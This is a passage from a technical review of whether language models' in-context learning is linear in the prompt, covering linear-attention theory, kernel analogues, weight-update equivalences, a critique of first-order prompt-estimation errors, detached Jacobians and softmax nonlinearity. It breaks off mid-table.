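where Λ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, tr(Λ) is the sum of its diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix and N is the number of demonstrations in each training prompt.

If N is large, G is close to the inverse of Λ, which is what a linear task requires. When each label is w·xᵢ, the average of label times input is roughly Λw, and multiplying this by the inverse of Λ gives roughly w.

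If N is small, the layer gives answers that are too close to zero. For uncorrelated inputs with variance one in d dimensions, G is N/(N + d + 1) times the identity. With 20 dimensions and 40 demonstrations per training prompt, the factor is 40/61, so the layer would return only about 66% of the right answer even if a test prompt contained unlimited demonstrations. Training on prompts of 1,000 demonstrations would raise this to 98%. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett show that the excess error is the sum of a term proportional to 1/M, where M is the number of demonstrations in the test prompt, and a term proportional to 1/N².

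They also found that when the labels in a prompt come from a nonlinear function, the trained layer returns the answer of the best linear predictor for that task, given long enough prompts. For example, if the inputs are standard Gaussian numbers and each label is the cube of its input, the best linear predictor for a query q is 3q. The layer therefore outputs about 3 for the query 1 and about 6 for the query 2, where the true values are 1 and 8. If each label is instead the square of its input, the best linear predictor through the origin is flat, and the layer outputs about zero for every query.

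This is a stronger kind of linearity than the local linear assumption requires, since the layer is linear in the query as well as in m. It also makes the layer rigid. If every demonstration input in a linear task is multiplied by c and the labels scale to match, the right answer to a given query stays the same, but the layer's answer is multiplied by c² because G is fixed. This is one of several ways the layer fails outside its training range.

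### How much training the rule needs

Lu and colleagues analysed training on a limited number of tasks, whereas Zhang, Frei and Bartlett had assumed an unlimited number. The layer's output is linear in its learned parameters as well as in its summary of the demonstrations, so training it amounts to a large ridge regression. This let Lu and colleagues use random matrix theory to calculate the error in the limit of many dimensions. Some of their derivations are heuristic, but simulations with 100-dimensional inputs agree closely with the predicted errors.

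They found that the number of demonstrations per prompt and the number of distinct training tasks should grow in proportion to the dimension d, and the number of training prompts in proportion to d², because G has d² entries. With no ridge penalty, the error grows without limit as the number of training prompts approaches d², then falls as more prompts are added. *Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* attributes this peak to variation in the learned parameters from one training set to another.

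The theory also gives a condition for learning from context rather than memorising. Lu and colleagues compared the layer's error on new tasks with its error on training tasks. In the limit of long prompts and plentiful training prompts, the gap shrinks steadily as the number of distinct training tasks rises towards the dimension d, and is zero once it reaches d. In 100 dimensions, a layer trained on 50 tasks does better on those tasks than on new ones, while a layer trained on 150 does equally well on both. In *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention*, Letey (2025) contrasts this with a predictor that assumes every prompt comes from one of its training tasks, for which the gap closes exponentially slowly.

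### The same rule without attention

Training a very different learner can help show whether the linear rule is specific to attention. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) used kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. This is equivalent to linear regression on a fixed set of features. They joined all the numbers in a prompt into one long vector and trained the kernel method to predict the missing label.

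With few training prompts, the method applies the average of the training tasks to every query. With more, it learns the degree-three term Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·q), where each product contains a label, an input and the query. This is the linear-attention rule with G proportional to the identity. With L demonstrations per prompt, this term recovers a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of the true coefficients, the same shrinkage factor as in Zhang, Frei and Bartlett's result when the training prompts have the same length.

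With still more training prompts, the method adds higher-degree terms containing powers of Σ yᵢxᵢ. These pull its predictions towards the nearest training task, and it begins to memorise. Its predictions are linear in the query at every stage, but roughly linear in the summary only at the middle stage. Turnbull and Simon conclude that a model which generalises to new tasks is underfitting. Memorising the training tasks gives the lowest training error, and the linear rule is a simpler approximation that the model learns first.

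This explains the linear rule differently from the gradient-descent results. The rule may appear because it is the simplest useful function of the prompt, whatever the architecture, and further training may replace it with a nonlinear one. Attention does, however, learn the rule from far fewer training prompts than the kernel method. The kernel method needs roughly L²d²/2 prompts to reach the degree-three term, which is 320,000 for 40 demonstrations in 20 dimensions, while linear attention needs on the order of d², or 400.

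The number of training tasks matters less than how evenly they cover the possible directions. Turnbull and Simon trained a network with fixed random features on just four three-dimensional tasks, chosen to average to zero and to vary equally in every direction. The network began to learn the degree-three term after about a million training prompts, and once it had learned it, generalised almost perfectly to new tasks. It still had not memorised the four tasks after a billion prompts.

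### Context as a change of weights

The results for linear attention depend on removing the softmax. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, keep it, and describe the effect of a prompt as a change to the network's weights. They consider a transformer block, which consists of an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Let A(x) be the attention layer's output for the query token x alone, A(C, x) its output when the context C comes first, and W the first weight matrix of the feedforward network. Removing the context and adding

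ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x))A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to W leaves the block's output unchanged. To check this, multiply ΔW by A(x). The factor A(x)ᵀA(x)/‖A(x)‖² equals 1, which leaves W(A(C, x) − A(x)), exactly what the missing context would have contributed. The change has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The proof works for any layer that can process a token with or without context, including recurrent layers. For blocks with a skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, the final bias has to change as well.

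The theorem is exact, but it would hold however nonlinear the block's response to the prompt was, so it gives little evidence about whether that response is linear. It relies on the same algebra as the matrix f(z)zᵀ/‖z‖² described earlier, which reproduces any function at one point. Suppose W is the identity, the attention output without context, A(x), is (1, 0), and the context changes it to (1, 2). Then W + ΔW turns (1, 0) into (1, 2). The same ΔW has no effect on another query whose attention output without context is (0, 1), so that query needs its own update. A different context also needs a different update, and under softmax attention the update is generally not linear in the context.

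Dherin and colleagues also show that adding context tokens one at a time changes the weights in steps that resemble gradient descent. However, they define the error function at each step from that step's weight change, which one could do for any sequence of weight matrices. Their experiments are more informative. They trained a single block on linear regression and compared the effect of reading demonstrations with that of fine-tuning the feedforward weights on the same demonstrations. Over 100 trials with two-dimensional inputs, the test error fell similarly, but not identically, under both procedures. The theorem covers only one block and the first token generated.

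### The objection that these are toy models

A network trained only on linear regression will presumably learn to do linear regression, which may reveal little about a network trained on text. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only "a limited part of a complex process". Dherin and colleagues cite later studies that criticised linear layers and regression prompts as unrealistic assumptions and found discrepancies between in-context learning and actual gradient descent. There is better evidence about some of these simplifications than others.

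Garg and colleagues trained deeper networks with softmax attention in 2022, before most of this theory existed. Their main model had 12 layers and 9.5 million parameters, and the inputs had 20 dimensions. The squared error, divided by the dimension, was 0.02 after 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 after 40. Memorising the training tasks can't explain errors this low, because the best match among the 32 million random coefficient vectors used in training would have given an error of about 0.2.

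Garg and colleagues found that the gradient with respect to the query pointed along the true coefficients when the prompt had 20 or more demonstrations, and along the part of them that the demonstrations determine when it had fewer. They averaged these comparisons over 1,280 prompts. The model had evidently computed a linear rule for the query from the prompt, but it wasn't the one-layer rule. A baseline that estimated the coefficients by averaging label times input, which is the one-layer rule with G equal to the identity, did far worse than the model. The model performed much more like least squares, which is linear in the labels but not in the demonstration inputs.

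Softmax networks also resemble the single layer in how they handle nonlinear tasks. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, trained a GPT-2 model, a standard small transformer, on 20-dimensional linear regression and tested it on quadratic functions and small neural networks. Given enough demonstrations, its error approached that of a linear model fitted to the same demonstrations by gradient descent. Its error also peaked at exactly 20 demonstrations, as is typical of linear models fitted in 20 dimensions. But another GPT-2 model, trained on quadratic functions, behaved like a fitted quadratic model on other tasks. The training tasks therefore determined which rule these networks applied.

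A single layer of linear attention computes a linear rule because it can't represent anything more complicated. Mahankali and colleagues proved that the best weights still perform a step of linear regression when the training labels come from a broad class of nonlinear functions, including random neural networks of any depth. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that adding feedforward layers removes this limit, because the network can first compute nonlinear features of each input and then use attention to fit a linear model to those features. Of these constructions, this is probably the most plausible for a language model, and it would make the response linear in the labels without making it linear in the text.

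Lu and colleagues tested their predictions on softmax transformers with 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. Their theory predicts that error peaks at a number of training prompts that grows as d², where d is the number of dimensions. The measured exponents were 1.66 for softmax attention alone, 2.13 for two full blocks and 2.08 for three. The gap between new and familiar tasks also closed near or somewhat before the predicted number of tasks. These results support the theory's predictions about how much training data the networks need, but Lu and colleagues don't expect the algorithm itself to carry over. They also doubt that the peak would appear in language models, which rarely train on the same text twice.

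To test the kernel result, Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks each. All the models first came close to ridge regression. According to the theory, models later memorise because a finite set of tasks departs from a Gaussian distribution. One such departure is in kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. When Turnbull and Simon reduced this departure, the model began memorising later, and when they removed it, the model kept generalising throughout training. This is good evidence that the order of learning is similar in transformers, at least for linear regression tasks.

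*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the weight-change theorem to the block used in Google's Gemma language models, which has a gated feedforward network and extra normalisation. The equivalence is again exact, as long as no entry of one internal vector is zero. But the extension is no better evidence of linearity than the original theorem.

None of these replies involves a model trained on text. Wang and colleagues tested one, Llama-3-8B, on a task that a general-purpose linear learner should be able to do. They took words from the model's vocabulary and assigned each one of ten labels using a random linear map of its embedding. The model's accuracy was close to the 10% expected from guessing, though it did much better when it could look up the answer from an earlier copy of the same word. A GPT-2 model trained on the classification task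 learned to do it, so they attribute Llama's failure to unfamiliarity with the task. The test was demanding, because Llama-3-8B's embeddings have 4,096 entries and least squares would itself need thousands of demonstrations to recover the map exactly. Still, the result is no evidence that training on text had taught this model to fit linear rules to arbitrary word embeddings.

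## The view that trained language models are nearly linear around a given prompt

Researchers who study the theory of linear attention start from a simplified network and then check whether real models resemble it. Another approach is to measure how real models respond when their prompts change, without first identifying the mechanism. Zhang and colleagues did this for seven trained language models with 1 to 34 billion parameters. They used the output and gradient at one prompt to estimate the output at other prompts, and reported errors of less than 1%. If the apparent meaning of this figure is right, the local linear assumption is a good approximation for these models over that range of prompts, regardless of their internal mechanism.

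### The estimation procedure

Zhang and colleagues judge a set of demonstrations by its average loss on training queries. The loss is higher when the model gives the right answer a lower probability. Their procedure estimates the loss of a candidate set in four steps.

1. Pick a random set of demonstrations as the anchor prompt, and pad all prompts on the right to the same length. The method compares prompts position by position, so if a new demonstration is one token longer than the old one, every later token moves along a place and counts as changed.
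2. For each training query, run the model on the anchor prompt followed by the query. Store the output (a logit, if there are two possible answers) and its gradient with respect to the embeddings.
3. Compress the gradient. For a 128-token prompt in a model with 4,096-entry embeddings, it has 524,288 entries. Multiplying it by a matrix of random Gaussian numbers reduces it to 400. Zhang and colleagues tried sizes from 200 to 1,000 and found little benefit beyond 400.
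4. For each candidate set, subtract the anchor's embedding from the candidate's, compress the difference with the same random matrix, and take its dot product with the compressed gradient. Add the result to the anchor's output, convert the sum to a loss, and average over the queries.

Suppose the anchor gives a logit of 2 for the right answer and the dot product is 0.3. The estimated logit is then 2.3, and the estimated loss is 0.096, compared with the anchor's 0.127.

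Three selection methods use these estimates. One of them, the random-ensemble method, draws 500 to 2,000 random sets of 3 to 8 demonstrations, chooses up to ten of them as anchors, and averages the estimates from the anchors. A demonstration's score is the average estimated loss of all the sets that contain it, and the demonstrations with the lowest scores go into the final prompt. Five anchors brought the error below 1% on a movie-review task and below 5% on a graph task. Each anchor needs its own model run and gradients, so five anchors take about five times as much computation as one.

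The greedy method builds the prompt one demonstration at a time and uses a new anchor at each step. The shortlist method first finds the demonstrations most similar to the queries, then ranks them by the loss estimated for each one alone.

### The reported errors

The main accuracy test used SST-2, a collection of movie reviews labelled positive or negative. Zhang and colleagues drew a random anchor prompt with 50 demonstrations, estimated the logits for other random 50-demonstration prompts, and compared the estimates with the model's actual logits. They grouped the prompts by distance from the anchor, measured as a percentage of the length of the anchor's embedding vector.

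The paper's error measure is the squared relative error, (ε/f)², averaged over the queries, so a 10% error counts as 1%. Each cell in the table below gives the paper's squared error, followed in brackets by its square root, which is the typical size of the relative error.

| Distance from anchor | DeepSeek-7B | Llama-13B | CodeLlama-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–20% | 0.21% (4.6%) | 0.06% (2.4%) | 0.06% (2.4%) |
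| 20–25% | 0.30% (5.5%) | 0.08% (2.8%) | 0.06% (2.4%) |
| 25–30% | 0.51% (7.1%) | 0.09% (3.0%) | 0.08% (2.8%) |
| 30–35% | 0.53% (7.3%) | 0.28% (5.3%) | 0.13% (3.6%) |
| 35–40% | 1.40% (12%) | 0.37% (6.1%) | 0.30% (5.5%) |

The 1.40% error for DeepSeek-7B contradicts the claim in the text that the error stays below 1%, even before taking the square root. The appendix gives results for the other four models, and three of them have larger errors in every band than any model in the table. In the farthest band, the error is 0.96% for Llama-3.2-1B, 1.6% for OPT-1.3B, 2.8% for Llama-3.2-3B and 5.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. The last would mean a typical miss of 23%. The caption variously labels these figures a residual sum of squares, a relative error and a mean squared error, so they may not be on the same scale as those in the table. If they are, four of the seven models exceed 1% in the farthest band.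 On four other datasets, the error exceeds 1% in 7 of the 28 model-dataset combinations and is at most 2.5%.

*Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (Zhang, Duan and Zhang, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers and a third, reports a similar figure, a relative error of 0.51% for in-context learning. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) applies a first-order expansion to prompts that mean the same thing, but lists the approximation among its limitations.

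The distances are also hard to interpret. If all token embeddings had the same length and were at right angles to each other, changing a share p of the tokens would move the prompt by a relative distance of √(2p). Changing only 8% of the tokens would then produce a distance of 40%. Two random sets of 50 movie reviews should differ in far more places than that, yet Zhang and colleagues found that over 80% of random sets were within 30% of the anchor. Padding, shared wording and similarity between embeddings would all reduce the distance, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much each contributes.

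### Would the anchor's own output do as well?

A more serious problem is that the error measure compares the prediction error with the size of the output, although the method is supposed to predict the change in the output. A much simpler method would ignore the gradient and predict the anchor's output for every new prompt. If the anchor's logit is 2.0 and the new prompt's is 2.1, this prediction has a squared relative error of (0.1/2.1)², or 0.23%. That is about as good as the best DeepSeek-7B entry in the table, even though the prediction ignores the effect of changing the prompt. But if the logit rises from 2 to 4, reusing the anchor's output gives an error of 25%, and a method with an error of 0.21% would be impressive.

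So the table is evidence of linearity only if outputs vary a lot between prompts. Zhang and colleagues don't report how much the outputs vary, and neither the main text nor the appendix includes a comparison with the reused output.

The errors grow more slowly with distance than expected, which gives some reason for suspicion. By Taylor's theorem, the error of a first-order approximation should grow roughly with the square of the distance, at least for small moves. The distance grows by a factor of 2.1 from the middle of the nearest band to the middle of the farthest, so the typical error should grow by a factor of about 4.6. It grows by a factor of 2.2 to 2.6 in the table, and by 1.8 to 2.8 for the four models in the appendix. This is closer to the growth expected from reusing an output unchanged, because a smooth function changes roughly in proportion to distance. The comparison is crude,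 since the moves may be too large for the squared rule to apply, and prompts in different bands may differ in other ways. Still, one would expect the errors to rise faster if the gradient had accounted for most of the proportional change.

The compression step could produce the same pattern. Replacing the full vectors with 400 random combinations adds a random error to the dot product of about 1/√400, or 0.05, times the product of the two vectors' lengths. The true dot product is the product of the lengths times the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the correction stands out from the noise only if this cosine is above about 0.05. Two random vectors with 524,288 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.0014. The gradient and the change of prompt aren't random vectors, so their cosine may be much larger, but Zhang and colleagues don't report it.

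The paper states that random projection preserves inner products up to the same relative factor as distances, but the lemma it cites doesn't guarantee this for vectors that are nearly at right angles. If the cosine between them is below 0.05, dropping the correction would usually give a better estimate of a single output than computing it with random projection. Averaging over hundreds of queries and several anchors reduces the noise in the final scores, so the method could still select good demonstrations.

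Other results in the paper suggest that the choice of prompt sometimes makes little difference. In one test with three demonstrations, accuracy was the same whether the labels were correct, generated by the model or shuffled at random (about 0.895 on SST-2 and 0.742 on CR, a set of customer reviews). Zhang and colleagues also say that the order of eight demonstrations hardly matters, because the variance of the loss across orderings was below 2% of the mean loss. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because variance is in squared units. If the mean loss were 0.5, the standard deviation could still be nearly 0.1, a fifth of the mean.

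Their experiment with synthetic data is just as ambiguous. They trained a small transformer on 20-dimensional linear functions, as Garg and colleagues had done, and found that the estimation error fell to nearly zero as the number of demonstrations rose past 20. With that many demonstrations, any noise-free set from the same function determines the same answer. A model that has learned the task will give nearly the same output for all of these sets, so reusing the anchor's output would also give an error near zero.

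Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, use a scale that would avoid the problem. They copy part of a model's internal state from one input to another and report the effect as a multiple of the change in log-odds between the two inputs. On this scale, reusing the old output would give an error of 100%. Measuring Zhang and colleagues' errors this way would show how much of the change their estimates capture.

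### Selecting demonstrations with the estimates

Selection tests the gradient better than the error table does, because it requires the estimates to differ between prompts. If the method only reused the anchor's output, every candidate would get the same score and the choice would be arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues compared selection methods on six datasets with DeepSeek-7B. Three datasets involve sentiment, and the others involve checking whether a graph contains a particular edge, adding two numbers under modular arithmetic, and working out how a sequence of coin flips ends. The table below gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. Each is the best result for prompts of 3 to 8 demonstrations, averaged over three random seeds. The third column gives the best score among five earlier methods for each dataset.

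| Dataset | Random choice | Best earlier method | Greedy, with estimates | Random ensemble, with estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poem Sentiment | 55.3 | 44.0 | 74.1 | 76.6 |
| SST-2 | 76.9 | 90.4 | 94.2 | 91.6 |
| CR | 78.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 97.0 |
| Edge Existence | 85.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Modular Addition | 66.9 | 67.5 | 73.0 | 80.1 |
| Coin Flip | 35.3 | 74.1 | 60.6 | 75.2 |

The random-ensemble method has the highest score on five datasets and beats every earlier method on all six. Most of the improvement comes from Poem Sentiment and Modular Addition. On the other four datasets, its lead over the best earlier method is only 1.1 to 2.1 points, and on Coin Flip it is smaller than the variation between seeds. Still, the large differences from random choice show that the choice of demonstrations can matter a great deal when the prompt has only a few. This makes it less likely that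 outputs are nearly constant in general, though they may still be nearly constant across prompts with 50 demonstrations.

The new methods differ from the earlier ones in both how they search and how they compute losses, so these comparisons can't separate the two effects. The shortlist method gives a cleaner test because one of the five earlier methods runs the same search with actual losses from the model. The version with estimated losses scored slightly lower on five datasets and the same on Edge Existence, an average drop of about 1.4 points. On Poem Sentiment, it scored 43.3, compared with 44.0 for actual losses and 26.3 for selection by similarity alone. In the same order, the scores were 64.1, 67.5 and 52.2 on Modular Addition, and 47.6, 50.1 and 37.1 on Coin Flip. On these three datasets, the estimates kept between 78% and 96% of the improvement that actual losses gave over similarity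 alone.

This is the paper's best evidence that the gradient contains information about other prompts, but it is evidence only about ranking. A ranking can be useful even when the estimated changes in the loss are much too large or too small. For example, an estimate that always predicted half the true change would still put the candidates in the right order.

The computational savings don't depend on how accurate the estimates are. On Coin Flip, greedy selection ran 37.7 times faster with estimates than with actual losses, and the random-ensemble and shortlist methods ran 19.7 and 17.3 times faster. On SST-2, the speed-ups were 19.0 times for greedy selection, 10.8 for the random ensemble and 6.7 for the shortlist. With DeepSeek-7B, greedy selection on Coin Flip took 1.6 GPU-hours with estimates, and the random ensemble took 0.1.

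The approximation works less well at the start of greedy selection. Zhang and colleagues say that errors can be high when the prompt contains few demonstrations, and that greedy selection matched the full procedure when estimation began after the third step. But running three of eight steps in full would limit the speed-up to about sixfold, even allowing for the shorter prompts in the early steps. The 37.7-fold speed-up presumably comes from runs that used estimates almost from the beginning, so greedy selection may not offer the full speed-up and the full accuracy at the same time.

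### An exact linear equation for one prompt

Golden's detached Jacobian reproduces a model's output far more accurately than Zhang and colleagues' estimates do. In his first version, the relative error was about one part in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and one part in a thousand with 16-bit arithmetic. A later version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, reduced it to less than one part in ten trillion with 64-bit arithmetic. The error shrinks as the arithmetic becomes more precise, so it is only rounding error. Golden obtained near-exact reconstructions for Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi 4, Ministral, OLMo 2 and a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek R1.

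The method works because freezing the normalisation divisors, sigmoid factors and attention weights leaves only linear operations. RMSNorm, the normalisation in Llama 3, divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. For the vector (3, 4), the divisor is 3.54 and the result is (0.85, 1.13). With the divisor fixed at 3.54, the operation multiplies any input by 1/3.54. The linear layers have no constant terms, so the model reduces to one matrix for each input token. Together, these matrices reproduce the model's output because each frozen value is the one the model computed for that input.

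The ordinary Jacobian does not have this property. Golden multiplied it by the input and got a vector far from the output. RMSNorm illustrates why. It maps both (3, 4) and (6, 8) to (0.85, 1.13), so its slope in the direction of the input is zero. Multiplying its Jacobian at (3, 4) by (3, 4) therefore gives (0, 0).

That failure is not evidence against the first-order approximation, which starts from a known output and uses the ordinary Jacobian only to estimate the change. For a move from (3, 4) to (6, 8), it correctly predicts no change in the output, whereas the frozen version wrongly doubles the output to (1.70, 2.26). Golden therefore uses a different matrix from Zhang and colleagues, for a different purpose. The detached Jacobian's accuracy at one prompt is not evidence about the size of ε at another, because one can always write f(z) as A(z)z if the coefficients may change with the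 input.

A detached Jacobian can change a lot even where the ordinary slope stays the same. For example, the function z + 1 satisfies the local linear assumption exactly, with a coefficient of 1 and a constant of 1. If we write it as a coefficient times z, with no constant, the coefficient is 2 at z = 1 and 1.1 at z = 10. Golden warns that the detached Jacobian will be "extremely different" a short distance away, and he attributes this to the strong curvature of the model's response, but such a difference is not evidence against the local linear assumption.

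Golden did apply the matrix to other prompts in one small experiment, but to steer the model. He computed a detached Jacobian from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of a new phrase, and mixed the result into the model's internal state. Given "Here is a painting of the", Qwen 3 8B then continued with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. Without steering, it had described a scene with two people. The matrix is useful for steering because it brought the old prompt's answer into the new context, but this also suggests that the old prompt's coefficients would predict the new prompt's ordinary output poorly. Golden reports only three such examples and calls them pilot results.

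The other main finding is that the detached Jacobians have very low rank, so a few directions account for most of their effect. He measured this with the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches its main input directions. A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 1.02, although three directions affect its output. Over 100 short phrases, the average stable rank for the first input token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the stable rank of the cumulative matrix up to each layer fell steadily with depth.

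The leading directions often correspond to recognisable words. For the phrase "The bridge out of Marin is the", the leading input directions in Llama 3.2 3B were close to the embeddings of "bridge", "Marin" and "is", and the leading output directions corresponded to possible next words such as "most" and "first".

If the ordinary Jacobian also had low rank, most small changes to a prompt would have little effect on the output, which would help to explain why both a first-order estimate and a reused output could be accurate. Golden's measurements don't show that it has low rank, because they concern the detached matrices and short phrases without demonstrations. Computing the full set of matrices for an 8-token input took about 10 seconds with Llama 3.2 3B, and for inputs of just over 400 tokens he could compute only the leading direction for each token. In Zhang and colleagues' long-prompt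 tests, each demonstration was about 60 tokens long, so a prompt with 50 demonstrations would have about 3,000 tokens.

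## The view that in-context learning is nonlinear in the examples

Zhang and colleagues' tests don't settle whether a language model's output changes linearly with its prompt, and there are good reasons to expect that it doesn't. Most language models use softmax attention, whose weights depend exponentially on the prompt's contents. Demonstrations also seem to work partly by showing the model which task it faces, and its confidence about that can't rise above 100%. Theorists have also proved that transformers can learn nonlinear functions from a prompt. Each of these reasons rules out some kind of linearity, but not always the kind that the local linear assumption requires.

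### Softmax attention as a local average

For each token in the prompt, an attention layer computes a key, which it compares with a vector q from the query token, and a value, which it passes on. The output of softmax attention is

Σ sᵢvᵢ, where sᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ).

If the query and keys stay fixed, the weights sᵢ are constants and the output is exactly linear in the values vᵢ. But the keys appear inside an exponential, and all the weights share a denominator, so changing one key changes the weight of every token.

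For the earlier demonstrations (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the query 3, with the inputs as keys and the labels as values, the match scores are 3 and 6, the weights are 0.047 and 0.953, and the output is 3.91. If only the labels vary, the output is 0.047·y₁ + 0.953·y₂, however much they change. If the second input x₂ varies instead, the output follows an S-shaped curve between 2 and 4. The slope at x₂ = 2 is 0.27, so the first-order estimate at x₂ = 0 is 3.36, while the true output is 2.09.

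The layer is linear in the values, but no ordinary edit to a language model's prompt changes the values alone. Each token's key and value are computed from the same vector, so replacing a label changes both. From the second layer on, the replacement also changes the vectors of the tokens that follow.

### A local line instead of a local average

The demonstrations fit y = 2x, which gives 6 at the query, but softmax attention outputs 3.91 because a weighted average of 2 and 4 can't exceed 4. Zuo, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Local Linear Attention*, analyse this by treating an attention layer as a regression, with the keys as inputs and the values as labels. Linear attention and its relatives fit one line to the whole prompt, while softmax attention takes a local average, giving most weight to the values whose keys lie near the query. This average matches the standard statistical method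 exactly if the model normalises its queries and keys. Their proposed replacement, local linear attention, fits a line to the keys near the query and uses its value there. With two demonstrations and no penalty on steep slopes, the line passes through both points and gives 6.

They prove how the expected squared error of each method depends on the number of examples n and the dimension d.

| Method | Error | Condition |
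|---|---|---|
| One line for the whole prompt | stays above a positive constant | the true function isn't linear |
| Local average | shrinks like n^(−3/(d+3)) | the function is steep enough at the edge of the data |
| Local line | shrinks at least as fast as n^(−4/(d+4)) | the function is smooth |

The exponents come from a trade-off in choosing the width h of the neighbourhood. A neighbourhood contains about n·h^d examples, so noise adds about 1/(n·h^d) to the squared error. In the middle of the data, the errors from neighbours on opposite sides of the query balance out. Near the edge, the neighbours all lie on one side, and the average is off by an amount proportional to h. The edge region's share of the space is also proportional to h, so it adds about h² × h = h³ to the squared error. A local line corrects for the slope, which leaves an error proportional to h² everywhere, or h⁴ when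 squared. Choosing the h that minimises the total squared error in each case gives the two rates.

In one dimension, 100 times as many examples would cut the local average's error by a factor of 32 and the local line's error by a factor of 40. In 64 dimensions, the same increase would cut these errors by only about 19% and 24%. The theoretical advantage of the local line is therefore small in high dimensions, where both methods learn very slowly. The proof also assumes that examples beyond a certain distance get no weight, whereas softmax gives every example some weight.

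Zuo and colleagues ran single untrained layers on sequences of 1,024 examples, divided into segments that each had their own linear rule and region of the input space. Before the first change of rule, ridge regression, which fitted a single line to the whole prompt, had the lowest error. After it, local linear attention had the lowest error and kept improving within each segment, while softmax attention did not improve with more examples from the same segment. The task suits local linear attention because the right answer within each region is a line. In another task, where trained models had to track items that swap places, local linear attention did no better than softmax attention.

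The results for language models are less clear. In *Parallax*, Zuo, Pai and colleagues (2026) trained models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters using a variant that needs less computation because it learns a correction to softmax attention instead of solving for the local line. With the Muon optimiser, the variant lowered the larger model's perplexity on WikiText (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) from 18.11 to 17.08 and raised its average accuracy on nine tests from 61.4% to 62.5%. With the more common AdamW optimiser, the smaller model's perplexity fell only from 25.30 to 25.01 under one training schedule and from 26.68 to 26.63 under another. When Zuo and colleagues added an adjustable gate on the correction, training with AdamW reduced the gate to about 0.26, and the model did about as well as an ordinary transformer. The benefit of a slope term in a language model thus seems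 to depend heavily on the training method.

In local linear attention, the line describes how the answer changes with the query, and the demonstrations determine the line's coefficients. Despite the similar name, this is not an instance of the local linear assumption. For a fixed query, the output is still a weighted sum of the values, with weights that depend nonlinearly on the keys. The comparison is evidence against using linear attention as a substitute for softmax attention, but it provides little evidence about the slope of either one's output with respect to the prompt.

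A nonlinear layer doesn't always fit the examples better than a linear method. In *On the Interpolation Error of Nonlinear Attention versus Linear Regression*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025) calculated how well a linear readout of one attention layer can fit the data in its own prompt. On random inputs, nonlinear attention generally had a larger error than linear regression. The gap disappeared or reversed when the inputs contained a consistent signal, particularly if the attention weights were aligned with it. They also found that attention whose nonlinear function has no linear component can't fit the data at all. These results assume fixed weights and measure error only on the fitted examples, so they don't show which method would predict new examples better.

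### Softmax attention in long prompts

One reply to the argument from softmax is that the nonlinearity can average out. *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (Boursier and Boyer, 2026) studies a single softmax layer whose prompt tokens are independent draws from one distribution. The layer weights each token t in proportion to exp(u·t), where the vector u depends on the query. If the tokens are Gaussian with mean m and covariance Γ, this weighting shifts the mean to m + Γu and leaves the shape of the distribution unchanged. As the prompt grows, the output therefore approaches V(m + Γu), where V is the matrix that turns tokens into values.

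When the mean is zero, this is VΓu, which is linear in Γ for a fixed query. If each token contains an input and its label, Γ includes the average of label times input, the same summary of the demonstrations that linear attention uses. So in long Gaussian prompts, the output of softmax attention, like that of linear attention, is linear in a summary of the demonstrations but not in the demonstrations themselves.

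The Gaussian condition matters as much as the length. Suppose every token is either +1 or −1, and u and V are both 1. In an infinitely long prompt, the output is −1 if all the tokens are −1, 0.76 if half of them are +1, and 1 if all of them are +1. A linear response would give 0 in the middle case. Boursier and Boyer's convergence bound covers such tokens, but it shows only that the output converges to a limit, and here that limit is nonlinear. Text consists of discrete tokens that depend strongly on one another, so it satisfies neither the Gaussian nor the independence assumption.

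Convergence can also be slow, because a few tokens with very large match scores can dominate the average. The bound on the expected squared gap between the result for a prompt of length L and the limit is proportional to ln(L)/L^(c/σ²), where σ measures how widely the tokens spread and c depends on the layer's weights. Doubling σ divides the exponent by four. If the exponent was 1, and we ignore the logarithm and the constant in front, reducing the bound tenfold would then take a prompt 10,000 times as long, rather than ten times as long.

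Boursier and Boyer also prove that a softmax layer trained on linear regression reaches nearly the lowest possible error if the prompts are long enough, although they don't say how long that is. In their experiments with five-dimensional Gaussian inputs, linear attention had a lower error than softmax attention at every length, and the gap narrowed as the prompts grew. This supports using linear attention to study one layer on long regression prompts, but gives much less support for applying the results to a deep model given eight demonstrations.

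### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

The next argument doesn't depend on the architecture. If a model uses demonstrations to infer which latent concept applies, each demonstration shifts the probability it assigns to each concept, and a probability can't keep rising linearly because it can't exceed 1.

Suppose two concepts are equally likely at first and imply different answers, and each demonstration adds 1 to the log-odds of the right answer. After n demonstrations, the probability of the right answer is 1/(1 + e⁻ⁿ). A first-order approximation at the start would use this curve's initial slope, which is 0.25 per demonstration.

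| Demonstrations | Probability | Line from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 95% | 125% |
| 5 | 99% | 175% |

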